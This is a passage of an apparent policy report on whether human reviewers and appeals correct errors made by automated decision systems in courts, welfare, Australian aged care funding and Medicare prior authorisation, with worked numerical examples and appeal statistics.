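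The overrides mostly did harm, raising the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than random choices. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm were probably only about six people, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges in the study as 62.

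Courts should not simply obey their algorithms, however, because in one court overriding the algorithm may have been sensible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use before trial. When the score was available, decisions matched its recommendation about 70 percent of the time, but they were neither more nor less accurate than decisions made without it. A later analysis of the same trial found that the score's recommendations alone would have produced more mistakes than human judgement alone, including more unnecessary cash bail.

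The trial may also have involved only one judge, even though it covered 1,891 cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes it as an experiment on "a judge". If so, the result is good evidence about that judge but weak evidence about how others would respond.

A small online experiment, *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), had more worrying results. It gave 292 people a prediction task and let them choose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate participant. They chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. Being able to adjust the recommendation before it became final made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but it also made the resulting decisions less accurate. Participants who could make adjustments were less likely to do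 so when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

The online participants had neither the training nor the case file that an official would have. The result still matters for policy, because an agency may promise human review to make a system acceptable to people, and the promise can work even if reviewers let the worst errors through.

### Selective adherence

A reviewer might also follow the software for some groups and override it for others. The tendency to accept advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned is called selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their school board experiments by changing the name of the low-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typically Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

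In the second experiment, 12.3 percent of 792 participants of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch one. This evidence is fairly weak, because the difference is statistically significant only when testing for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.04), not when testing for one in either direction (p = 0.08).

Most of the gap also came from people who thought human consultants had produced the scores. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced them, the figures were 11.6 percent for the Moroccan surname and 10.6 percent for the Dutch one. The experiment was too small to show whether selective adherence differs between human and machine advice, but it gives no reason to think algorithms make it worse.

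The civil servants in the third experiment did the opposite, dismissing the low-scoring teacher in 5.0 percent of cases if she had the Moroccan surname and in 8.3 percent if she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but people also try to give acceptable answers in surveys, and the same officials might act differently with a full caseload.

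Records from American courts are more troubling. Lee and colleagues report Albright's finding that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation and impose harsher bail conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, departures from the algorithm's advice tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants.

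But officials' discretion can also reduce a disparity. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues of child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Under the algorithm alone, the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation would have differed by 20 percent. The screeners' own decisions narrowed the gap to 9 percent, though this does not prove that their individual decisions were more accurate. An agency can't know in advance whether its reviewers will correct a biased system or add a bias of their own, so it has to compare their overrides across groups.

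### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that reviewers have information the software lacks. The successful bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study used the algorithm's information much as the others did, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, they said they gave weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to jail other defendants who posed little risk.

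Extra information therefore does not guarantee better decisions. It helps people who can tell what is relevant, but gives others more ways to make mistakes. The successful judges were similar to their colleagues in political affiliation and had about as much experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An agency could not easily have identified them from their careers.

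Human review also adds little when reviewers rely on the same wrong data as the system. The hotline screeners could compare a faulty score with a correct record, but Michigan's investigators often could not, because they worked from the same averaged wages as MiDAS.

Reviewers may leave even a visible fault uncorrected if they have no reason to treat it as a fault. In the European experiment, the professionals could see the discrimination because plus and minus signs on the screen showed how an applicant's gender affected the grade. But they earned money for choosing applicants who performed well, not for choosing fairly. In later interviews, 13 of the participants described their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

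Feedback may explain some of the disagreement between laboratory studies. In one well-known experiment on predicting reoffending, ordinary people did about as well as an algorithm, but they learned after each case whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in similar experiments without immediate feedback. Officials rarely get such feedback. A caseworker who confirms a wrongful refusal may hear nothing more about it unless the claimant appeals. Professionals in the European experiment complained that they could not tell whether their decisions, or the system's, had turned out well.

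These studies offer little evidence on whether training, a popular remedy, works. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend it, and their participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. Angelova and colleagues think judges might do better if taught which facts outside the algorithm matter, but neither study tested training.

Workload probably matters too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which it changes how people respond to automated advice, and people in laboratory studies rely more on a displayed score when they are short of time. The admissions officers were also under pressure because applications had risen, yet the score had little influence on them. They had experience and real discretion, and nobody expected them to follow the score.

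In laboratory studies, researchers can plant an error and count who finds it, but participants usually read a tidy description and face no consequences. In field studies, researchers observe real officials with real files, but often cannot know what the right decision would have been. Unusually, De-Arteaga and colleagues could study a real workplace where they knew some scores were wrong.

Reviewers' behaviour can also change as they use a tool repeatedly. Some officials may stop checking recommendations after a long run of correct ones, or stop paying attention to warnings after many false alarms. Others may gradually learn when the tool tends to be wrong. Wang and Baiocchi found 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, but only 51 took account of these changes.

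Wang and Baiocchi therefore distinguish a tool's immediate effect on a first-time user from the habituation effect, the difference that earlier use makes. A tool could help beginners and harm experienced users, and it would then look successful in a short trial. The Dutch participants made a single decision and the European professionals made 12, so their behaviour is little evidence of how a caseworker would act in her third year with the same tool.

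### What carries over to benefits and care

The hotline studies by De-Arteaga and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues examined child protection, which is close to social care. The evidence on judges comes from criminal courts, the European experiment simulated hiring and lending, and the admissions experiment took place at a university. These results apply to benefits offices only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some tasks than for others.

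The poor performance of the bail judges is most relevant to fraud-risk scores and other predictions, because bail also depends on a prediction, and no document can show that a defendant will come to court. A benefit refusal usually depends on a fact, which a payslip in the file may settle. The hotline screeners are therefore a better guide to whether reviewers will catch a factual error in a calculation, provided that the reviewers can obtain the correct record.

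Language models may make that harder. The research on scores and recommendations does not fully transfer to them, and Wang and Baiocchi note that many such models fall outside their framework because it assumes a single recommended decision. Research on hiring gives some reason for concern. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wilson and colleagues, which reports that biased recommendations from a language model altered people's decisions.

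A model can also give an official a summary of the file instead of a score. She can check a score against the file, but if she reads only the summary, she will not notice a payslip that the model left out, however careful she is.

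## What does a reviewer need in order to correct a decision?

An official's ability to correct a decision depends on her effort and on conditions such as whether she has a correct record to check against. Michigan's fraud investigators may have been as conscientious as the hotline screeners who disregarded faulty risk scores, but the investigators often had no such record.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four requirements for a person who oversees a system: causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access (a suitable grasp of the relevant facts), enough self-control to choose a course of action and follow it through, and intentions that fit the role.

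In a benefits office, causal power means that an override takes effect. Epistemic access requires the evidence and the competence to interpret it. Self-control depends heavily on time, because a tired official with a long queue may intend to check a file but never do it. Fitting intentions are harder to maintain if a reviewer's pay or appraisal depends on how many claims she refuses. Strength in one area rarely makes up for weakness in another. For example, an expert with the whole file can't correct a mistake if the software won't accept her correction.

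### Power to change the result

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework shows how officials can have a legal power that their software doesn't support. Unemployed Australians must complete "mutual obligations", such as appointments and job searches, to keep their benefits, and the framework penalises those who don't. A 2022 law change gave officials at Services Australia, which pays the benefits, more discretion over whether to cut off a payment. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the largely automated system to match.

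Between April 2022 and July 2024, the system therefore kept cancelling payments without the human oversight that the law now required. Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found the cancellations unlawful. His media release, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, described the likely effect on these job seekers as "profound, if not catastrophic".

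Press counts of the cancellations differ. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) gives 964, while Brookes, in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, gives more than 1,000. Some of the people affected might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, but nobody can say how many because no official did so.

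An agency can test this condition with an invented case. A staff member enters it in a test copy of the system, overrides the result, and follows the case until the payment and the letter come out. The override should change both and still be in place after the overnight update. Some of the Dutch systems would fail this test because staff could only attach a note to a wrong decision. The agency should also compare the number of approvals and minutes it takes to override a result with the number it takes to accept one. Services Australia would have found the fault in 2022 if it had repeated the test whenever the law changed.

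Software can also limit an official's judgement while leaving the decision to her. The US Social Security Administration introduced the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) to guide disability claims examiners through the agency's five-step legal test. It prompts them for findings along the way and assembles these into a written explanation. This makes it harder to forget a step and leaves a record that other officials can follow.

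But the design of such a program also influences which facts an examiner thinks about. A claimant might be able to stand, walk and lift well enough to work, but only on three unpredictable days a week. If no field asks how the claimant's condition varies, the examiner has to realise without prompting that this matters and find somewhere to write it down. An agency could test for this problem by giving examiners invented claims in which the decisive fact fits none of the fields, then comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who judge the same claims from the file alone.

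### Access to the evidence

A reviewer who sees only the data that the software used can do little more than check its arithmetic. To find errors in the data, she needs another source, such as a payslip, a doctor's letter or a phone call to the employer. To know where to look, she also needs to know which facts led to the result. The Dutch officials who examined high-risk childcare applications did not know which facts had led to the high-risk rating.

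A reviewer also has to be willing to question the automated output. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong*, Anderson examined a complaint from a man he calls Mr D about how the Department of Home Affairs had handled protection visas for him and his family. Anderson concluded that agencies must accept that an automated output could be wrong and be prepared to check it when someone raises a serious question.

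To test whether reviewers have access to the evidence they need, an agency could collect 50 past decisions that it knows to be wrong and give them to its most experienced reviewer. She would have no time limit, but only the documents and contacts that ordinary reviewers have. If she can demonstrate the error in 30 of the decisions, the agency can expect human review to correct roughly 60 percent of such cases at most. More training or smaller caseloads would not help with the other 20, because the evidence isn't available to reviewers.

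An agency could run a similar test on summaries written by language models. It would remove one decisive fact from each of several summaries, then give some reviewers only the summaries and others the summaries with the original documents. If the second group does no better, its members probably aren't opening the documents.

### Time

Suppose an official has a seven-hour day and 60 decisions to review, which gives her seven minutes for each. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can check 35 decisions and approve the other 25 without checking them, or skim all 60. Her approvals look the same in the agency's records either way.

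The agency can find out how long a proper check takes by timing experienced staff on a random sample of files, including the long ones. It can then compare the result with the time its targets allow. If system logs show that an official approved a refusal four seconds after opening it, she did not read the medical report. A long time in the log is weaker evidence that she did read it, since she may have left the file open while doing something else.

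Reviewers usually need more time to override a decision than to accept it. If accepting a result takes one click and overriding it takes 20 minutes of forms, an official who has to clear 60 cases a day loses the time for almost three cases with each override. An agency that wants honest reviews has to include that time in her workload.

### Competence

A competent reviewer understands both the subject and how the system tends to go wrong. A nurse may know what a person with Parkinson's disease needs but not that the software ignores symptoms that come and go, while a programmer may know how the software handles symptoms but not what the person needs.

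A natural way to test reviewers is to give them a mix of correct decisions and planted errors, with the full file and enough time for each case. The agency should record separately how many wrong decisions and how many right ones they overturn, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every error. The test also needs a fairly large number of cases. If one reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. If a team catches 120 of 200, its plausible range is about 53 to 67 percent, which is precise enough to act on.

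Agencies should tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught the planted errors, because these are among the few cases in which the agency knows the right decision.

### Independence from targets

A reviewer can have the power, evidence, time and skill to correct a mistake and still have a reason to leave it alone. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states in January 2026. Private contractors use AI and other tools to check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules, usually before the patient receives them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, pays the contractors a share of the savings.

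Only a licensed clinician can decide that a treatment does not qualify. She may be fully able to correct the software, but her employer, the contractor, earns more if the refusal stands. The agency has tried to offset this by adjusting the contractor's payments for the quality of its work and by letting doctors resubmit requests. The payment scheme is a good reason to watch the refusals closely, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

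Targets can also favour speed over savings, and some pressure comes from outside the agency. An assessor sitting in an old man's kitchen with his worried daughter may find it hard to give him less help than the two of them expect.

An agency can begin by asking whose pay, ranking or contract would change if a reviewer overturned more decisions. It can then send copies of the same files to reviewers who work under the target and to reviewers who don't. If those under the target overturn fewer wrongful refusals, the difference measures how much the target harms claimants.

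### Australia's aged care assessment tool

Since November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much funding each person gets from Support at Home, Australia's programme of subsidised home care for older people. The assessors who interview these people cannot change that amount.

The programme has eight levels of funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a mistake of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The assessor enters the person's answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests of matters such as mobility, memory and continence. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another determines the person's priority in the queue. According to the French-language outlet SocialMag,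 the assessor still helps to plan the care and approves some services, but only within the limits of the automated result.

The tool originated with a royal commission on aged care, which recommended in February 2021 that a single assessment process replace the separate ones used for different services. The health department tested the questionnaire in 2023, collecting 22,002 assessments, and asked the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data. Their cautious report is in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom-of-information law.

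Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside human funding decisions. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect funding. Their review did not cover whether it would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

The way the designers built the algorithm leaves the same question open. The Hindustan Times article explains that, ideally, they would have followed many people to see what care those people needed and whether it worked. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need, which they can disagree about.

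The department prepared a new manual for assessors for release on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. Under the manual, assessors could override the algorithm only to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a permanent move to residential care. They were not to override it to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. Lynda Henderson, who had helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become prescriptive.

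The legal position was confusing even inside the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The department's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) describes decisions about funding levels as automated, but an official wrote in an internal email of 14 October 2025 that assessment delegates, the staff who formally approve care, would in practice make those decisions.

By late March 2026, about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Aged Care Guide gives some of the outcomes. Reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 people withdrew their requests and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59 percent of the 224 decisions in the first two groups. People with the clearest grievances are the most likely to ask for a review, so the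 error rate among all assessments is probably much lower, but nobody has measured it.

### What the Ombudsman found

Anderson published his report on the assessment system on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered it unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace its decisions, even ones they considered clinically inappropriate. According to Orange City Life, he also wrote that the department did not, and perhaps still does not, understand "key components of the legal framework it created".

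EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman also called the tool a "technological black box", because the public could not find out how answers led to results. He found that the department had failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and access to the business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

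The department had neither checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications nor enforced the quality-control terms of their employers' contracts, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Anderson also thought the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite her considerable needs.

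The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that assessment delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also recommended a review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, better explanations of how to challenge a result, and stronger audits.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Anderson said that many outcomes were inappropriate. The complaints make this believable, but they cannot show whether the algorithm does worse than the assessors it overrules. Anderson has much stronger evidence that the person best placed to notice the algorithm's mistakes cannot correct them.

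The department's main defence is that funding is limited and a standard method gives people with the same clinical needs the same support. It also cited the 22,000 trial assessments of 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department's large-scale testing of its questions does not show how the final algorithm performs when nobody can correct it.

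The government has made several concessions. In June 2026 it changed how officials could correct errors in assessments, though HelloCare considered this inadequate in *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026). In July, according to the software company CareVision (2026), it announced plans to let delegates refer complex cases to the department if the funding result did not reflect a person's needs. Anderson doubted that this would be enough.

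On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm, but Anderson could not yet say whether outside experts would be able to reproduce its results. Ten days later the government announced another review route for certain decisions. EconoTimes reports that a route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and that an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

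The department only "noted" the recommendation to let delegates substitute their own decisions, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. Aged Care Insite reports that the Senate had already passed an opposition bill to restore the override, but the government moved to shut down debate on it. A Senate committee has also called for the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, in an interim report with 19 recommendations (summarised in Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*).

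Referral to the department gives an official the power to change a result, but that official has not met the applicant, who has to wait for them to read the file. Referral may work for a few unusual cases. If the algorithm is often wrong, the department will have either a long queue or a strong incentive to define "exceptional" narrowly.

### The case for barring overrides

The best argument for the Australian rule is equal treatment. Two women of the same age with the same frailties should get the same help, but one may have a persuasive son at the interview while the other is alone. If assessors can raise the funding level, the woman with the son will probably get more. People who are good at dealing with officials already have advantages in most public services, and letting assessors override the level freely gives them another.

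Overrides can also introduce bias, as the records of American judges suggest, and can add more errors than they remove. The Australian evidence does not rule out that assessors' overrides would do the same.

The third concern is cost. Assessors meet applicants but not taxpayers, so most of their overrides are likely to increase spending. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has said that A$4 billion was wrongly allocated under the previous system. Open Forum accepts that this may be true, but objects that correcting such errors does not give people a system they can understand and contest. The figure also doesn't measure how much money the new algorithm misallocates. To compare the two systems, the department would have to measure misallocation in the same way for both.

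The argument from equal treatment also has a weakness, because an algorithm treats people alike if they have the same questionnaire answers, even if their needs differ. It may consistently underrate a condition that the questions capture badly. The answers also depend on the assessor, who decides how to record a vague reply about falls or forgetfulness. Since the department did not check that all assessors were qualified, it cannot be confident that people with similar needs have similar answers recorded.

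The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department attributed inappropriate results to what assessors had entered. That will sometimes be right. But assessors who can change the answers and not the result can get around the ban on overrides by recording a little more pain or a few more falls until the algorithm produces the level they think is right. This corrupts the data and hides a disagreement that an open override would have recorded.

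Barring overrides would be reasonable for an algorithm that had proved more accurate alone than with assessors' corrections. Australia could have tested this by asking assessors to record, before they saw the algorithm's result, the level they would choose, then having independent clinicians examine a sample of the disagreements. It could still run this test without letting anyone override the algorithm.

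### Between a free override and none

An agency can require an official to give reasons whenever she overrides a result. A sentence such as "the tool counts her as living with a carer, but he died in May" lets a colleague check the correction and shows the designers what to fix. But officials may then accept results because it is easier than overriding them. To balance this, an agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of accepted results, chosen only after the official has decided.

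It can also ask for a second signature. The reviewer in the earlier example corrected 30 of the software's 50 errors but added about 48 new ones. Suppose a colleague now has to approve each override, and she approves 80 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. Together they correct 24 errors and add about 14, which brings the total down to about 40.

The drawback is that six people do not get a correction even though the reviewer found the mistakes in their cases. The gain also disappears if the colleague signs everything, or if she rejects overrides because they cost money. She should therefore see the file before she sees the reviewer's view, and she should have the same time and independence as the reviewer. The hotline screeners departed from faulty scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring a second signature does not necessarily prevent disagreement.

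A one-way override lets officials change a result only in the person's favour. This makes sense when a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful grant. It also means nobody loses support because an official dislikes them, although officials may still be more generous to some groups than to others.

Suppose an algorithm assesses 1,000 people for home care and places 80 of them one level too low and 60 one level too high. Assessors are allowed to raise a level but not lower it. They correctly raise 50 of the 80, and wrongly raise 43 (5 percent) of the 860 people whose level was right. The total number of errors falls only from 140 to 133, but the number of people with too little support falls from 80 to 30, and the number with too much rises from 60 to 103.

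The average gap between Australia's funding levels is about A$9,600, so the 93 changes would cost roughly A$900,000 a year. A little over half of that would go to the 50 people who need the money. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how badly those 50 would have fared without it. The estimate at least gives ministers a specific cost to debate, which a general appeal to consistency does not.

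A one-way override works less well for places in a queue. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 Australians were waiting for the level of home care the government had approved for them, according to Head Topics. If an assessor moves one of them forward, others wait longer without knowing that anyone made a decision about them. Overrides of priority therefore need a stricter check than overrides of funding, such as a second signature from someone who can compare the applicant with the people she would overtake.

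## What do appeals correct, and what do they miss?

If no official corrects a wrong decision, the person it affects has to challenge it, often while ill or short of money. Appeals can therefore be a poor check on the system even when they are an excellent remedy for the people who bring them.

### What an appeal has to contain

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and if they don't know that software was involved, they won't think to ask whether it had the right data. According to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), published on an independent Australian MP's website, at least 23 federal agencies were using automated decisions, but only four disclosed this on their websites.

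The notice has to give a reason that the person can contest. If it says "We counted £1,450 in wages from Harbour Café for March", she can reply that she left in February, but "You do not meet the income test" gives her nothing to check. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, describes Robert Austin, a Texas father who was living in his car with his daughter in December 2022 when the state refused them food and health benefits they qualified for. He kept calling to ask why and never reached anyone who could explain. Legal-aid lawyers later traced the refusal to the state's automated eligibility system.

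The person hearing an appeal must be free to decide the case afresh. In merits review, the reviewer weighs the evidence and makes the decision again, whereas in judicial review a court considers only whether the decision was lawful. Someone whose assessor underrated her illness needs merits review, because a decision can be lawful even if it underrates her illness. Merits review loses most of its value if the reviewer starts from the software's result and asks her to disprove it.

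Claimants and tribunals should both have deadlines. The claimant's deadline has to leave time to open the letter and collect evidence, which Michigan's 30 days often did not. British social security appeals that closed between April and June 2026 had taken an average of 37 weeks, according to the government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). In that time, someone wrongly refused £100 a week goes without £3,700. Another 129,000 cases were still open, 63 percent more than a year earlier, though the statisticians think they may have overcounted by about 5,000.

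An appeal can succeed too late to prevent harm. Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital. The Contrarian recounts that she won her appeal the day after she died.

Continuing to pay a benefit until the appeal ends protects people who already receive it. But if the agency can reclaim the money after a failed appeal, people without savings may be afraid to accept it. New applicants have no payment to continue, so they depend more on a quick decision.

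### Goldberg, Mathews and the price of a hearing

American courts have debated what appeal rights the constitutional guarantee of due process gives people. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City welfare recipients objected that the city could stop their payments first and hold a full hearing later. The Supreme Court ruled that a hearing had to come first, because people wrongly cut off from welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited. Recipients were entitled to notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question hostile witnesses, and a decision-maker who had not taken part in the original decision. They could bring a lawyer, but the government did not have to provide one.

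Justice Hugo Black dissented, warning that if agencies found it hard to take people off the rolls, they would investigate longer before adding anyone. The extra protection for current recipients would then harm new applicants.

Six years later, the Court refused to extend the same protection to George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out three factors that courts still use to decide what procedure is due:

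- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much an additional or substitute safeguard would probably reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would require

The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty, so recipients might have other resources. It also thought that doctors' written reports usually settled these cases, so hearings in person were less useful. It concluded that a later hearing with back pay was enough. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

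To see how the factors interact, suppose a data match suggests that 1,000 people have moved out of a state, and the agency wants to stop their welfare payments of $900 a month. The match is wrong for 100 of them. Anyone who appeals after the payments stop waits six months, so the private interest is the $5,400 that a household with no other income loses during the wait.

If the agency offers a hearing before it stops payments, 150 people ask for one, including 60 of the 100 wrongly matched. The hearings correct 50 of those 60 cases and cost $60,000, at $400 each. The agency also pays an extra month to the 90 people who had moved, which comes to $81,000 if it recovers nothing. In total, it spends $141,000 to spare 50 households six months without income, or about $2,800 per household. A court could well find that worthwhile.

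Suppose instead that the benefit is disability insurance, the dispute is over medical reports, and the hearings correct only 10 cases. The same spending comes to $14,100 per correction, and some recipients have other income, so the case for a hearing beforehand is much weaker.

Under *Mathews*, courts also consider substitute safeguards, which matter a great deal when software causes the error. If an official could phone all 1,000 people at $15 a call and discover 70 of the mistakes, the agency would correct more cases than the hearings did for about a tenth of the money. No court calculates this precisely, and the test doesn't set a dollar value on losing a home. It also assumes that somebody knows roughly how often the existing procedure goes wrong.

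### Seven in a hundred

Suppose 1,000 people have been wrongly refused a benefit. If 10 percent of them appeal and 70 percent of those win, appeals correct 70 of the wrongful refusals, or 7 percent. Another 30 people appeal and lose, and 900 never appeal.

A tribunal that never made a mistake would raise the number of corrections only from 70 to 100, while doubling the number of people who appeal to the existing tribunal would raise it to 140. The appeal rate therefore limits corrections more than the quality of the hearings does.

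An agency cannot tell from appeals how many of its refusals were wrong. It sees only how many people it refused, how many appealed and how many won. Suppose it refused 1,000 people, 100 appealed and 70 won. Even if the tribunal judged every case correctly, these figures are consistent with very different error rates. If the agency was right about all 900 people who didn't appeal, its error rate was 7 percent. If it was wrong about one in ten of them, the rate was 16 percent. If it was wrong about them as often as about the people who appealed, the rate was 70 percent.

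People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so a 70 percent success rate on appeal usually overstates the error rate among people who don't appeal. But some people with strong cases never appeal. Severe depression, for example, can qualify someone for some benefits but also keep them from opening their post. It can be a serious mistake to assume that people who don't appeal agree with the decision. In Michigan, reviewers reversed 70 percent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

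The parties in *Mathews v. Eldridge* disagreed about which reversal rate to use. Eldridge's side pointed out that hearings reversed 58.6 percent of the decisions that reached them. The rate was 3.3 percent of all decisions to stop benefits. The Court thought Eldridge's figure overstated the problem and insisted on considering the overall rate as well. But the overall rate treats every decision that was not appealed as correct, which nobody had shown.

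An appeal may succeed because the claimant added a medical report or explained an answer for the first time, even if the first official made no mistake with the evidence available. The refusal still harmed the claimant, who was entitled to the benefit, but the remedy might be a better application form instead of better software.

### What the official figures show

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps disabled people in England and Wales with extra costs. Officials decide claims after a health professional's assessment, so PIP is evidence about appeals in general, not about automation. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to review it (a "mandatory reconsideration"), and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

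DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million first decisions made after assessments between January 2021 and December 2025. Tribunals overturned 65 percent of the decisions that reached a hearing. But of all 3.6 million decisions, claimants had appealed against only 7 percent, and tribunals had overturned 3 percent. Both shares could rise, because some recent cases may still reach a tribunal.

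Those percentages include people who received an award, many of whom had no reason to appeal. DWP turned down 46 percent. Even if every appeal had come from that group, only about 15 percent of refusals would have led to an appeal, and tribunals would have overturned 6 or 7 percent of all refusals.

The American figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare cover. Insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore reversed about 9 percent of denials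 at least partly.

In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined how 19 insurers handled requests in June 2024 to enter a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of denials, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of the appealed denials.

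| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP first decisions, 2021–25 | 7% | 65% (at a hearing) | 3% |
| PIP award reviews, 2021–25 | 4% | 80% (at a hearing) | 1% |
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | about 9% |
| Nursing-facility denials, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | about 17% |

The PIP rows count all decisions, including awards, but the American rows count only denials, so the last column isn't comparable between the two countries. In each programme, most decisions went unchallenged, and most challenges that reached a decision succeeded.

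The inspector general concluded that the nursing-facility figures raised concerns about the denials nobody had appealed. That concern is reasonable even if only one in five of those denials was wrong, because the wrong ones would still make up 16 percent of all denials, about as many as the appeals corrected.

Success rates also vary too much for a high rate to be just the usual result of appeals. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the insurers in the same review overturned only 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. The figure for inpatient rehabilitation was 43 percent, according to the American Hospital Association. The initial nursing-facility denials therefore seem to have had a specific problem, either in the insurers' judgement or in the paperwork they received.

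KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage at 67 percent for 2025. This figure covers only the largest insurers and only non-urgent requests, so it doesn't show that the rate fell from the earlier 80.7 percent.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

In 2023, families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over a program called nH Predict. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) summarises their allegations that the program denied care that doctors had approved and that UnitedHealth knew the program's error rate was 90 percent. The families say the company kept using it because it expected fewer than 1 percent of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict only guided clinical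 staff and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

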